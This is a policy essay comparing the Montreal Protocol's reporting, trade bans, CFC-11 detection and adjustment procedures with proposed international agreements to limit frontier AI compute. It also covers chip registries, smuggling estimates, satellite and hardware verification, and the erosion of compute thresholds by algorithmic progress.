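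The ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not accepted the HFC limits starts only in 2033, but 169 countries had ratified the limits by November 2025, and at least three more had done so by August 2026. Most countries therefore joined at least seven years before the ban could affect them. This doesn't show that the ban was irrelevant, because companies plan ahead and the fund was also paying for HFC projects.

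### Refusing chips to outsiders

A ban on selling chips to non-members would probably be more effective than the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with them, at least at first. A country shut out of the CFC trade could build its own plant, as China and India had, whereas one that cannot buy from Nvidia or TSMC has almost no other supplier, provided that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all take part in the ban.

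If Taiwan could not join a compute treaty, an exception like the Montreal Protocol's for compliant non-members could let it keep trading while it follows the rules. Negotiators would have to word the exception carefully, since the Protocol's version refers to a "State".

Smuggling would weaken the ban on chips, as it has weakened American export controls on China. A country under the ban could also still buy the results of computing done elsewhere and sell the results of its own. If a non-member trains a model above the agreed limit and sells software written with it, customs officers in member countries would face the same problem as with the circuit boards, because the software may contain no sign of which model wrote it.

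### Registers and returns for chips

The Protocol's licensing and reporting paperwork would adapt well to compute. Plan A would register chip factories, companies that buy chips and the data centres that house them, and owners would need government permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Data centres that train models would also report basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. The resale permission serves the same purpose as an Article 4B licence, and the database resembles an Article 7 report that anyone can read.

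Chips are easier to check than gases because each one can carry a serial number. Suppose a country registers 500,000 H100s and inspectors ask to see 500 of them, picked at random. If 1 per cent of the registered chips are missing, the inspectors have a more than 99 per cent chance of noticing (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If only 0.1 per cent, or 500 chips, are missing, the chance falls to about 40 per cent, and the inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. Those 500 missing chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, so a rival government might want a larger sample than an accountant would.

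Sampling finds registered chips that have gone missing, but not chips that nobody registered. To find those, governments would have to compare the makers' sales with the buyers' registers, much as the Secretariat compares exports with imports. The two would have to match far more closely, because a gap of 5.5 per cent, as in the ozone figures for 2024, would amount to 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

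### Is this surveillance?

Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". They worry more about what enforcement would lead to than about the forms themselves. A government responsible for knowing where all the computing power is may claim the right to inspect any computer, and a worse government that later took over would inherit that right.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write the plan, replied on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that the rules resemble ordinary regulation of factories. He mainly compares them to the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. The United States registers and inspects the factories that make these medicines and the pharmacies that sell them, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Patients and doctors put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but Alexander sees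 no sign that the system has made the country less free. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent.

Nobody would need a licence for a laptop or phone. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and no one could gather that many in secret. Alexander also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules for some chip sales that require checks on customers' identities and physical security, and tests of the chips by an independent laboratory. Few people objected. He concedes one real loss of freedom, a ban after 2030 on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

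His reply is convincing about registering chips, which would affect a few thousand companies at most. It is weaker about monitoring how the chips are used, because inspectors looking for forbidden AI research could end up seeing the private work of millions of users. Pharmacy inspectors don't need to know patients' private thoughts. A limit on the number of chips avoids most of this problem, so people who worry about surveillance have a reason to prefer a national compute budget to detailed rules about use.

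Governments may object to inspections more than citizens do. American officials inspect American drug factories, but under Plan A, China could audit data centres in the United States. The ozone parties never had to accept similar audits, since no country feared that a rival's undeclared ozone-depleting chemicals would threaten its security.

### Breaches that cannot wait

Patience with breaches did the ozone treaty little harm. In 2023 North Korea consumed only about 25 ODP-tonnes more than it had promised, and even a late cut prevents the consumption that would have followed.

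With compute, one short breach could do most of the harm. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at full speed performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. If a country started a forbidden run of that size on 1 January 2027, under the ozone timetable its report would be due on 30 September 2028 and the parties would discuss it that November. By then the country would have had the model for 21 months, and suspending its chip imports would not take the model away. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, that capacity would also be more than five times as large as when the run began.

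Faster reporting would help, and data centres could report daily. The harder problem is how to respond to an apparent breach before it is confirmed. Five of the twelve apparent excesses for 2024 were errors in the figures, so automatic penalties would have punished at least five countries that had done nothing wrong.

A compute agreement could handle late forms and disputes about who owns a group of chips through a slow procedure like the Implementation Committee's. If inspectors found chips missing or a large undeclared training run, the other members could stop new chip deliveries within days, while inspectors investigated. If capacity were growing 2.5-fold a year, a country wrongly cut off for a month would miss additions equal to about 8 per cent of its capacity, and could catch up afterwards. Wrongly switching off its existing chips would do much more harm, because hospitals and banks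 would lose services they were using. The agreement could also be more lenient with a government that reports a breach before inspectors find it, to preserve the incentive that Russia had in 1995.

This scheme is an inference from the ozone record, and it would work better against small countries than large ones. The parties could overrule Russia in 1995 because it needed their money. The United States designs most of the chips and China is building its own supply, so a freeze on deliveries would not deter either for long. Both would probably also insist on a veto over any body that could act within days. If either country broke the limits, the main penalty would then be that the other stopped observing them too, which would end the agreement.

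## Undeclared production and how it was found

Two of the largest known violations of the ozone limits, CFC smuggling in the 1990s and secret CFC-11 production in the 2010s, did not appear in the figures that governments send the Implementation Committee.

### CFC smuggling in the 1990s

When developed countries stopped making CFCs for their own use in 1996, millions of their cars and air conditioners still ran on CFC-12. The chemical became scarce and expensive there, while factories in developing countries and Russia still made it cheaply.

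In the United States, a tax widened the price gap. By 1995 the tax was $5.35 a pound, or nearly $12 a kilogram, several times the price of CFC-12 abroad. Anyone who smuggled in ten tonnes avoided about $118,000 in tax alone.

Rough estimates for the mid-1990s put the illegal trade at 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year worldwide. The upper figure is nearly three times what the parties allowed for essential uses of CFCs in 1996. Smuggling was one of the main reasons the parties agreed in 1997 to license imports and exports. The trade shrank as old equipment wore out and fewer people needed CFC-12.

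Most smuggled CFCs came from factories that governments had declared, so smuggling mainly falsified the receiving countries' consumption figures. The CFC-11 case was more serious because the factories were secret.

### An unexpected rise in CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and old foam leaks its gas slowly, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that it instead fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and that the decline then slowed by about half.

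The amount in the air depends on how much people emit and how much sunlight destroys in the stratosphere, so scientists can work out emissions from the other quantities:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the year

One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration averaged roughly 247 parts per trillion, or 5.9 million tonnes. CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average in the model that Montzka and colleagues used, so about 103,000 tonnes broke down each year. But the concentration fell by only 2.1 parts per trillion a year, or 50,000 tonnes. Emissions of about 53,000 tonnes a year must have made up the difference.

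The full model gives 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for that decade and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–16. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, about as much CFC as the parties had allowed for all essential uses in 1996.

Changes in the winds could explain part of this, because they affect how quickly CFC-11 reaches the stratosphere and breaks down. When Montzka and colleagues simulated the actual weather of those years, they found that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. But the winds could not explain all of it, because with constant emissions the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one.

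Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, so a gas that factories are still releasing is more concentrated there than in the south. For CFC-11, this difference had grown by half. The second measurement came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from Asia every autumn. Levels there of two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together since 2009, but CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012.

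Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Another possible source was old foam, which held most of the 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11 left in products in 2008. But if countries' reports were accurate, the share leaking out each year would have had to double in 15 years. If demolition were the cause, emissions should have risen first in developed countries, which had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

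### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Two monitoring stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, were close enough to narrow the search. Their readings stay near the background level in clean ocean air and jump when the wind brings polluted air. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, these jumps grew after 2012, while stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no sign of rising emissions nearby.

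To find the source, the researchers used weather data to simulate how pollution travels. In a common version of the method, a computer model releases thousands of imaginary particles at the station and traces them backwards through days or weeks of weather. The pollution could have come from any land the particles cross near ground level. The model also calculates how much a given amount of emissions from each area would raise each reading.

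Suppose there are only two provinces, A and B. On Monday, every 1,000 tonnes a year emitted in A would add 2 parts per trillion to the station's reading, and every 1,000 tonnes in B would add 1. On Tuesday the wind has shifted, and the figures are 1 for A and 3 for B. The station measures 8 parts per trillion above background on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. If *a* and *b* are the two provinces' emissions in thousands of tonnes a year:

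2*a* + *b* = 8

*a* + 3*b* = 9

The only solution is *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, so A emits 3,000 tonnes a year and B emits 2,000. Separating the two areas required readings under different winds. Real calculations cover many more areas and use years of readings. Because the weather data and the measurements contain errors, researchers start from a plausible map of emissions and adjust it until it fits the readings, which gives a range instead of an exact answer.

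*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) found that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. Most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, as the researchers also explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions.

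Nobody has located the source of the remaining emissions. The two stations can observe well only a part of China with about 35 per cent of the country's population, so some of them could have come from elsewhere in China, or from other countries with no station nearby.

### The factories and China's response

Air measurements could identify a region but not a factory or an industry. Investigators on the ground identified those. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted making foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The *New York Times* also found foam makers using it.

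China inspected its foam and chemical industries in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. The authorities found and closed some illegal plants, according to The Conversation (2019). But inspectors found very little CFC-11 compared with the increase scientists had measured, so their findings alone would have made the problem look minor.

Emissions then fell quickly. Two studies published in 2021 estimated that global emissions dropped by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008–12. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, which was 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes less than in 2014–17. That region accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall.

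The 2021 studies also strengthened the case that factories in eastern China had made the gas. Emissions there of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which forms alongside CFC-11, had been higher than expected after 2013. Both fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, because foam makers could keep using CFC-11 for a while after factories stopped making it. Production therefore seems to have started falling in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018. Publicity and inspections probably helped end production but may not have started the decline.

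The total amount produced is still very uncertain because foam traps much of the gas. The 2021 estimates for 2013 to 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Developing countries' declared CFC-11 production had peaked at under 50,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s, so secret production may have matched or exceeded their legal peak. By 2020, between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of this CFC-11 remained in foam and other products. It will leak out over decades, but the ozone layer's recovery should not be delayed much if production has stopped.

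### Six years and several blind spots

CFC-11 emissions began to rise in about 2013. Montzka discussed the puzzling readings at two conferences in 2016, published the evidence for new production in 2018, and worked with Rigby and others to locate much of it in 2019. The search took that long partly because the extra 13,000 tonnes a year was only about 0.2 per cent of the CFC-11 in the air. Scientists needed several years of readings to tell such a small change from the effects of weather.

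The ozone treaty's own checks would probably have taken longer to find the undeclared production. Comparing exports with imports can reveal a missing shipment, but not gas that a factory secretly sells within its own country, because those sales change neither figure.

The gaps in the monitoring network were already obvious. In 2021 Ray Weiss, a leader of one of the global networks, said the parties were "taking steps" to measure more key regions, according to the University of Bristol. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties were still considering new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the operating arrangements for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed who would pay, who could use the data and who would be liable.

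### HFC-23

The largest gap between reported and measured emissions is for HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Governments already know where the HCFC-22 plants are, and they report that the plants destroy most of the gas.

*Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a chapter by Liang, Rigby and colleagues in the 2022 scientific assessment for the ozone treaty, estimated global HFC-23 emissions in 2019 at 17,200 ± 800 tonnes. Based on countries' reports and the destruction programmes in China and India, emissions should have been only 2,200 tonnes. The 15,000-tonne difference warms the climate as much as about 219 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is roughly 130 times the combined excess of the six countries that reported HFC consumption above their limits for 2024.

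Scientists considered whether HFC-23 might form in the air when other chemicals break down, but Liang and colleagues judged the one such source they assessed to be negligible. The Daily Climate's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* attributes much of the excess to Chinese plants, and also blames weak enforcement and vague treaty language. The duty to destroy HFC-23 as far as "practicable" leaves room to dispute whether a plant is in breach. Monitoring is poor in central China, India and Russia.

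By 2023, air measurements put global emissions at about 14,000 tonnes, lower than in 2019 but still several times what countries reported. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel has since updated its 2024 report on the gap. Scientists could not make anyone close it, and at the November 2026 meeting the parties asked for more analysis.

Air measurements can also confirm a government's figures. Liang and colleagues found that HFC emissions measured over Europe, the United States and Australia were close to what those governments had reported. An accurate report is more valuable to a government if other countries can check it independently.

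### Counting the world's chips

Computing releases no gas that spreads around the world, so foreign scientists cannot measure it from a mountain in Hawaii. A compute agreement would need other ways to do what the ozone scientists did: work out the world total, compare it with what countries had declared, and find where the difference came from.

Chipmakers' sales are the best substitute for the total number of chips. Any chips that investigators cannot trace from sale to owner could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's attempt to trace chips using public information. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

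Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. At full speed, a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just over a day, though nobody has shown that the untraced chips are all in one place or that their owners are doing anything wrong.

This method works only if investigators know about every factory. That was difficult with CFC-11, because a small plant could make it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret now or in the next several years. Undeclared compute is therefore more likely to come from existing factories, as smuggled CFCs mostly did.

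### Smuggled chips

Chips are already smuggled on a large scale, for the same reason CFCs were. American export controls make chips scarcer in China than elsewhere. The potential profit per kilogram is far larger for chips. The American tax on a kilogram of CFC-12 was about $12, while an H100 weighs a kilogram or two and costs around $40,000.

The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 suggests the trade continued on a large scale. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, or 0.6 per cent of Epoch's estimate, so court cases show very little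 of the smuggling.

Epoch's highest estimate for chips is more than five times its lowest, whereas scientists know global HFC-23 emissions to within about 5 per cent. Manufacturers' sales records would narrow the range for chips, and customs data can also help. Ansari reports that analysts can already use customs data to identify transit countries for restricted chips.

If an agreement limited world chip production, smuggling would give some countries more than their share. It would not raise the total, because the factories would already have counted each chip. For an agreement between the United States and China, an uneven split could be as serious as secret production.

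### Finding data centres

Satellites are the closest substitute for the air-monitoring stations, because a country can use them without the permission of the country it is watching. They can identify large data centres by the cooling equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Detection is much less reliable below that size.

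Anyone can also buy and examine commercial satellite images, so a government would find it harder to dismiss them as a rival's invention than to dismiss evidence from an intelligence agency. Public air data gave the CFC-11 findings similar credibility.

Whether a detection threshold of 10,000 H100s is low enough depends on the limit being enforced. Running at full speed, that many chips need nearly four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP but only 28 hours to perform 10²⁴. Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a national budget, or a ban on the largest training runs, than for enforcing the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a government might still manage to hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

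Investigators would need the cooperation of power companies to use electricity records, so the records are more useful to a government checking its own territory than to one checking a rival's. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

Inspectors could then visit the sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Even at the upper figure, five or six visits per working day would cover every site once a year. There are more such sites now, but the job would still be manageable. Visits need no new technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already combines them with cameras, satellite images and accounts of nuclear material. However, they require many staff, and an inspector sees only what is happening at the time.

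### Checks on the chips

Some proposed checks rely on the chips themselves. One would confirm a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip replies within four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area.

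This check would show where a chip is but not what it is doing. Like an air measurement, it depends on physics instead of the owner's word. H100s already contain security hardware that could support it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for the check would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Inspectors could check how owners use their chips by asking for proof of training. As a chip trains a model, it would save occasional snapshots of the model's internal numbers, and inspectors would later repeat parts of the training to see whether they got the same results. Researchers have described how this might work but have not yet developed a version secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

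The table gives Ansari's ratings from April 2026 for the main ways of checking compute.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Which chips are at a site | Available now |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rents chips, and for how long | Available now |
| Power monitoring | Where large computing sites are | Available now for rough detection |
| Analysis of trade data | Routes that smuggled chips may take | Available now |
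| Chip registry | Who owns each chip, from factory to disposal | Needs engineering work |
| Location checks by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering work |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much computing it has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | What kind of training it has done | Needs research |

Current methods are mostly good at finding and counting chips, which is another reason to base a national budget on installed capacity instead of operations. Ansari calls the shortage of mature methods for verifying treaties a "structural mismatch", but argues that hardware checks would be good enough, even if they could be defeated, as long as tampering left evidence that inspectors could find. Nuclear inspectors work to the same standard.

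### How quickly a breach must come to light

The ozone layer could tolerate a six-year search for undeclared production, but the parties to a compute agreement would need to find a large undeclared data centre within weeks or months.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, investigators would only have to search for hidden chips made before it began. If a country had hidden 5 per cent of the world's compute at the start and could add nothing to it, growth elsewhere would reduce that share to 2 per cent after a year and 0.8 per cent after two. The problem would therefore shrink by itself under an agreement about national shares. Under a tight cap it would shrink more slowly, as the hidden chips wore out.

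The danger from a forbidden training run would not shrink in the same way, because the hidden chips would still work and algorithms would keep improving. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should remain effective for longer. Most of the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

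## Why governments accepted the quotas and kept tightening them

Within three years of signing the Montreal Protocol, governments had agreed to replace a planned 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a full phase-out. They could move that fast partly because the treaty lets its parties change the limits without a new round of ratification.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers through an "adjustment". Article 6 has them review the limits at least every four years, after panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Article 2(9), as published by UNEP, sets out the next steps:

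1. The Secretariat sends any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. At the meeting, the parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can vote. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
4. An adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after formal notification.

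Suppose 120 developing and 45 developed countries vote on a proposal. If all the developing countries and 20 of the developed ones support it, it has 85 per cent of the votes but fails because it doesn't have a majority of the developed countries.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, found it "astonishing" that so few people had written about this procedure. Environmental treaties usually let countries opt out of a new rule or wait for them to ratify it. She notes that the 1987 text required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The parties replaced this test with the double majority in London in 1990.

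To add a chemical, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Ratification can take many years. In September 1999 the Protocol had 170 parties, but only 136 had ratified the London amendment of 1990, 99 the Copenhagen amendment of 1992 and 24 the Montreal amendment of 1997. The table shows some of the main changes of both kinds.

| Meeting | Adjustments | Amendments |
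|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End of CFCs by 2000 instead of a 50 per cent cut | More CFCs and two solvents; the fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End of CFCs moved to 1996 | HCFCs and methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 1997 | Earlier dates for some chemicals | Import and export licences |
| Montreal, 2007 | Earlier end of HCFCs | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | HFCs |

The last two rows show how much the procedure matters. HCFCs were already on the list, so the 2007 decision bound every party without ratification. Adding HFCs required an amendment that countries had to ratify. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding them in 2009, the parties agreed seven years later, and the United States ratified the amendment only in 2022.

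A compute agreement would need something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure to change national ceilings and update the weights given to different chips. But an adjustment under the Protocol takes about a year, with six months' notice before the meeting and six months' delay after it. At the recent rate, the world's computing capacity would grow 2.5-fold in that time.

The voting rules would be harder to copy. Under the 1987 test, the United States could block any change on its own because it has 72 per cent of the world's compute, but China could not. Under the double majority, each would have one vote among many and could be bound by a limit it had opposed. Neither government seems likely to accept that, so both would probably want a veto, which would let either stop the limits from tightening.

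### What the cuts were worth to the United States

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the treaty succeeded largely because the United States had so much to gain. The table shows the EPA estimates from the time that he reproduces, with money in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|---|
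| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit of controlling CFCs came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their CFC use. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. Its study helped settle a dispute within the administration, where the budget office had doubted that strict controls were worthwhile. American negotiators then asked for a 95 per cent cut, the European Community wanted a freeze, and they settled on 50 per cent.

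By these figures, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country had acted. Sunstein therefore denies that protecting the ozone layer was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by making no cuts while the others cut, so nobody cuts without an enforceable agreement. The United States still wanted a treaty because, as the bottom row shows, acting alone would have delayed the damage but hardly reduced it by 2100.

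These estimates are open to question because they put a money value on deaths more than a century away. Sunstein replies that officials' beliefs were what mattered. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and thought Sunstein had played down the differences between ozone depletion and climate change.

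Sunstein's explanation also works better for rich countries than for poor ones. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, an economic study of about 30 countries over 13 years, estimated that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty. Production tended to rise with income up to about $16,000 in 1986 dollars, so developing countries had the most growth in CFC production to give up. This fits with China and India refusing to join until a fund existed.

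Washington seems to expect that the United States would lose more than it gained if it limited compute without other countries. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wanted to stay ahead of China. The Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein's other case, may be a better guide to compute than the Montreal Protocol. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously but voted 95–0 against the kind of climate treaty that Kyoto became. Many American officials expected Kyoto to cost the country more than it gained.

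### Substitutes and the companies that sold them

DeSombre says that substitutes for CFCs were not already available when governments negotiated the treaty, contrary to the common assumption that existing substitutes made it easy to agree. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had stopped looking for new substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and started again only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. That year an industry group said that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available "in the foreseeable future". By 1988, DuPont and AT&T were announcing competitively priced substitutes for electronics, food packaging and other uses.

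According to Sunstein, American industry came to support controls in 1986 apparently because it had made progress on substitutes. He notes that European officials suspected it of developing them in secret, but DeSombre found no evidence of secret research. The dates she gives suggest that companies developed most of the substitutes in response to the prospect of a treaty, although DuPont's work in the 1970s must have given it a head start.

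Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Companies were unlikely to develop them without customers who had to buy them, and the treaty created those customers worldwide. American firms also expected strict laws at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules.

The companies' interests help explain why governments kept tightening the limits. Britain had resisted strong controls in 1987, partly to protect its CFC maker, Imperial Chemical Industries. By 1990 the company saw a market in substitutes, and the European Community was calling for a complete phase-out of CFCs. Some industry experts who served on the treaty's panels also changed their own firms' practices. DeSombre gives the example of oil and gas companies, which stopped relying on halons to fight fires after their representatives had studied the alternatives.

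Frontier AI has no agreed substitute. A hospital might replace a general model with a smaller one trained only to read scans, but a company that wants the most capable general model has no safer equivalent to buy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes research into AI systems with mathematical proof that they meet safety requirements, but adds that many developers treat this goal as out of reach.

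The CFC makers were wrong about substitutes in 1986, and AI developers could be wrong too. A binding limit would give developers a strong reason to look for substitutes. But chemists knew what a refrigerant had to do and could test in a laboratory whether a new one was likely to harm ozone, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a powerful AI model is safe.

AI companies resemble DuPont in wanting rules that cover their competitors. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development, but they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Unlike the AI companies, DuPont could expect to sell other products once the limits took effect.

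### Treaty design, trade and science

The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the treaty's design more credit than Sunstein does. He notes that it limits consumption as well as production, requires cuts from rich and poor countries alike, makes those cuts permanent, pays developing countries' costs and restricts trade with non-members. He considers the trade ban the main incentive. Countries believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out, which was to stop CFC production from moving abroad.

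Barrett overstates how much the trade ban did by itself, since China held out for money. His broader argument is more persuasive. A treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and he thinks that efforts to fix one of these problems usually make another worse. Canada, for example, joined the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above that target, and its government then gave up on meeting it.

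The compute proposals face the same problem. Governments should find Plan A's cap of fourfold growth a year fairly easy to accept because it requires little of them at first. Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not ready for a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would require a great deal of them.

Governments were more willing to act on ozone because the evidence kept getting stronger. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. Governments signed the treaty before they had firm proof of the cause, but in 1988 a NASA panel concluded that CFCs were mainly responsible. Ozone loss was also easy to picture and had a well-known effect, skin cancer. American shoppers cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half in the 1970s, before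 any law required it.

Experts on AI disagree much more than ozone scientists did about how large the danger is and where it begins, as the thousandfold spread in proposed training limits suggests. A serious accident might persuade governments to limit AI, as the ozone hole helped persuade them to limit CFCs, but the ozone hole appeared while there was still time to act, and an AI accident might not.

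### Was ozone an easy problem?

Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable", though he adds that the problem looks easy only in hindsight. DeSombre warns against drawing broad lessons. The treaty dealt with a limited set of man-made industrial chemicals, and the countries most worried about them had also made most of them.

Even so, thirteen years after the treaty was signed, DeSombre still feared that large developing countries would refuse to give up CFCs or would demand ever more money. China ended almost all CFC production ahead of its deadline, except at the illegal factories.

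In some ways AI looks easier to control than CFCs were. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments could track new chips fairly easily because so few factories make them, and notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A compute treaty would also have few essential members, since the United States and China together have 82 per cent of the world's compute. The ozone treaty needed nearly every country, because almost any of them could have built a CFC plant.

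Barnett expects governments to lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread and algorithms improve, possibly without noticing. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

### Better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, developers can therefore train better models under it every year. The table shows how much compute they would have needed to get the same results when the limit was set, and when a single H100 running for a year could match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieved then.

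| Yearly improvement | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after one year | After two years | When one H100 could match the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | After just over three years |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | After about ten months |

To keep a country's effective compute constant, the parties would have to cut its compute budget by two-thirds every year at the lower estimate and by 98 per cent at the higher one. Developed countries cut CFCs by three-quarters in 1994, but they needed only one more cut to reach zero. Even at the lower estimate, a compute budget would need cuts almost that large every year indefinitely, and many governments would probably give up long before a single chip was enough to train a dangerous model.

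With CFCs, by contrast, efficiency reduced the harm. A refrigerator that needed half as much CFC-12 did less damage to the ozone layer.

The range from 3 to 60 is very wide, and neither figure might hold under an agreement. A compute budget would also slow algorithmic progress if researchers find better algorithms mainly by running large experiments, but much less if they find them mainly by thinking or by having existing AI models do the research. Plan A is meant to keep algorithmic progress slow, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs that governments can see. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

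Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI models can do than how much compute goes into them. They propose limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The technical body of their proposed coalition would follow trends in AI and adjust the thresholds, which is the closest any of the proposals comes to Article 2(9).

### Holding back while a rival does not

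A country that cut its CFCs early lost some money but didn't become weaker than its neighbours, whereas a country that holds back on AI might.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. It mentions the Montreal Protocol as an example of an agreement whose terms the parties could check. In the paper's main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, and the leader would have that long to notice and respond.

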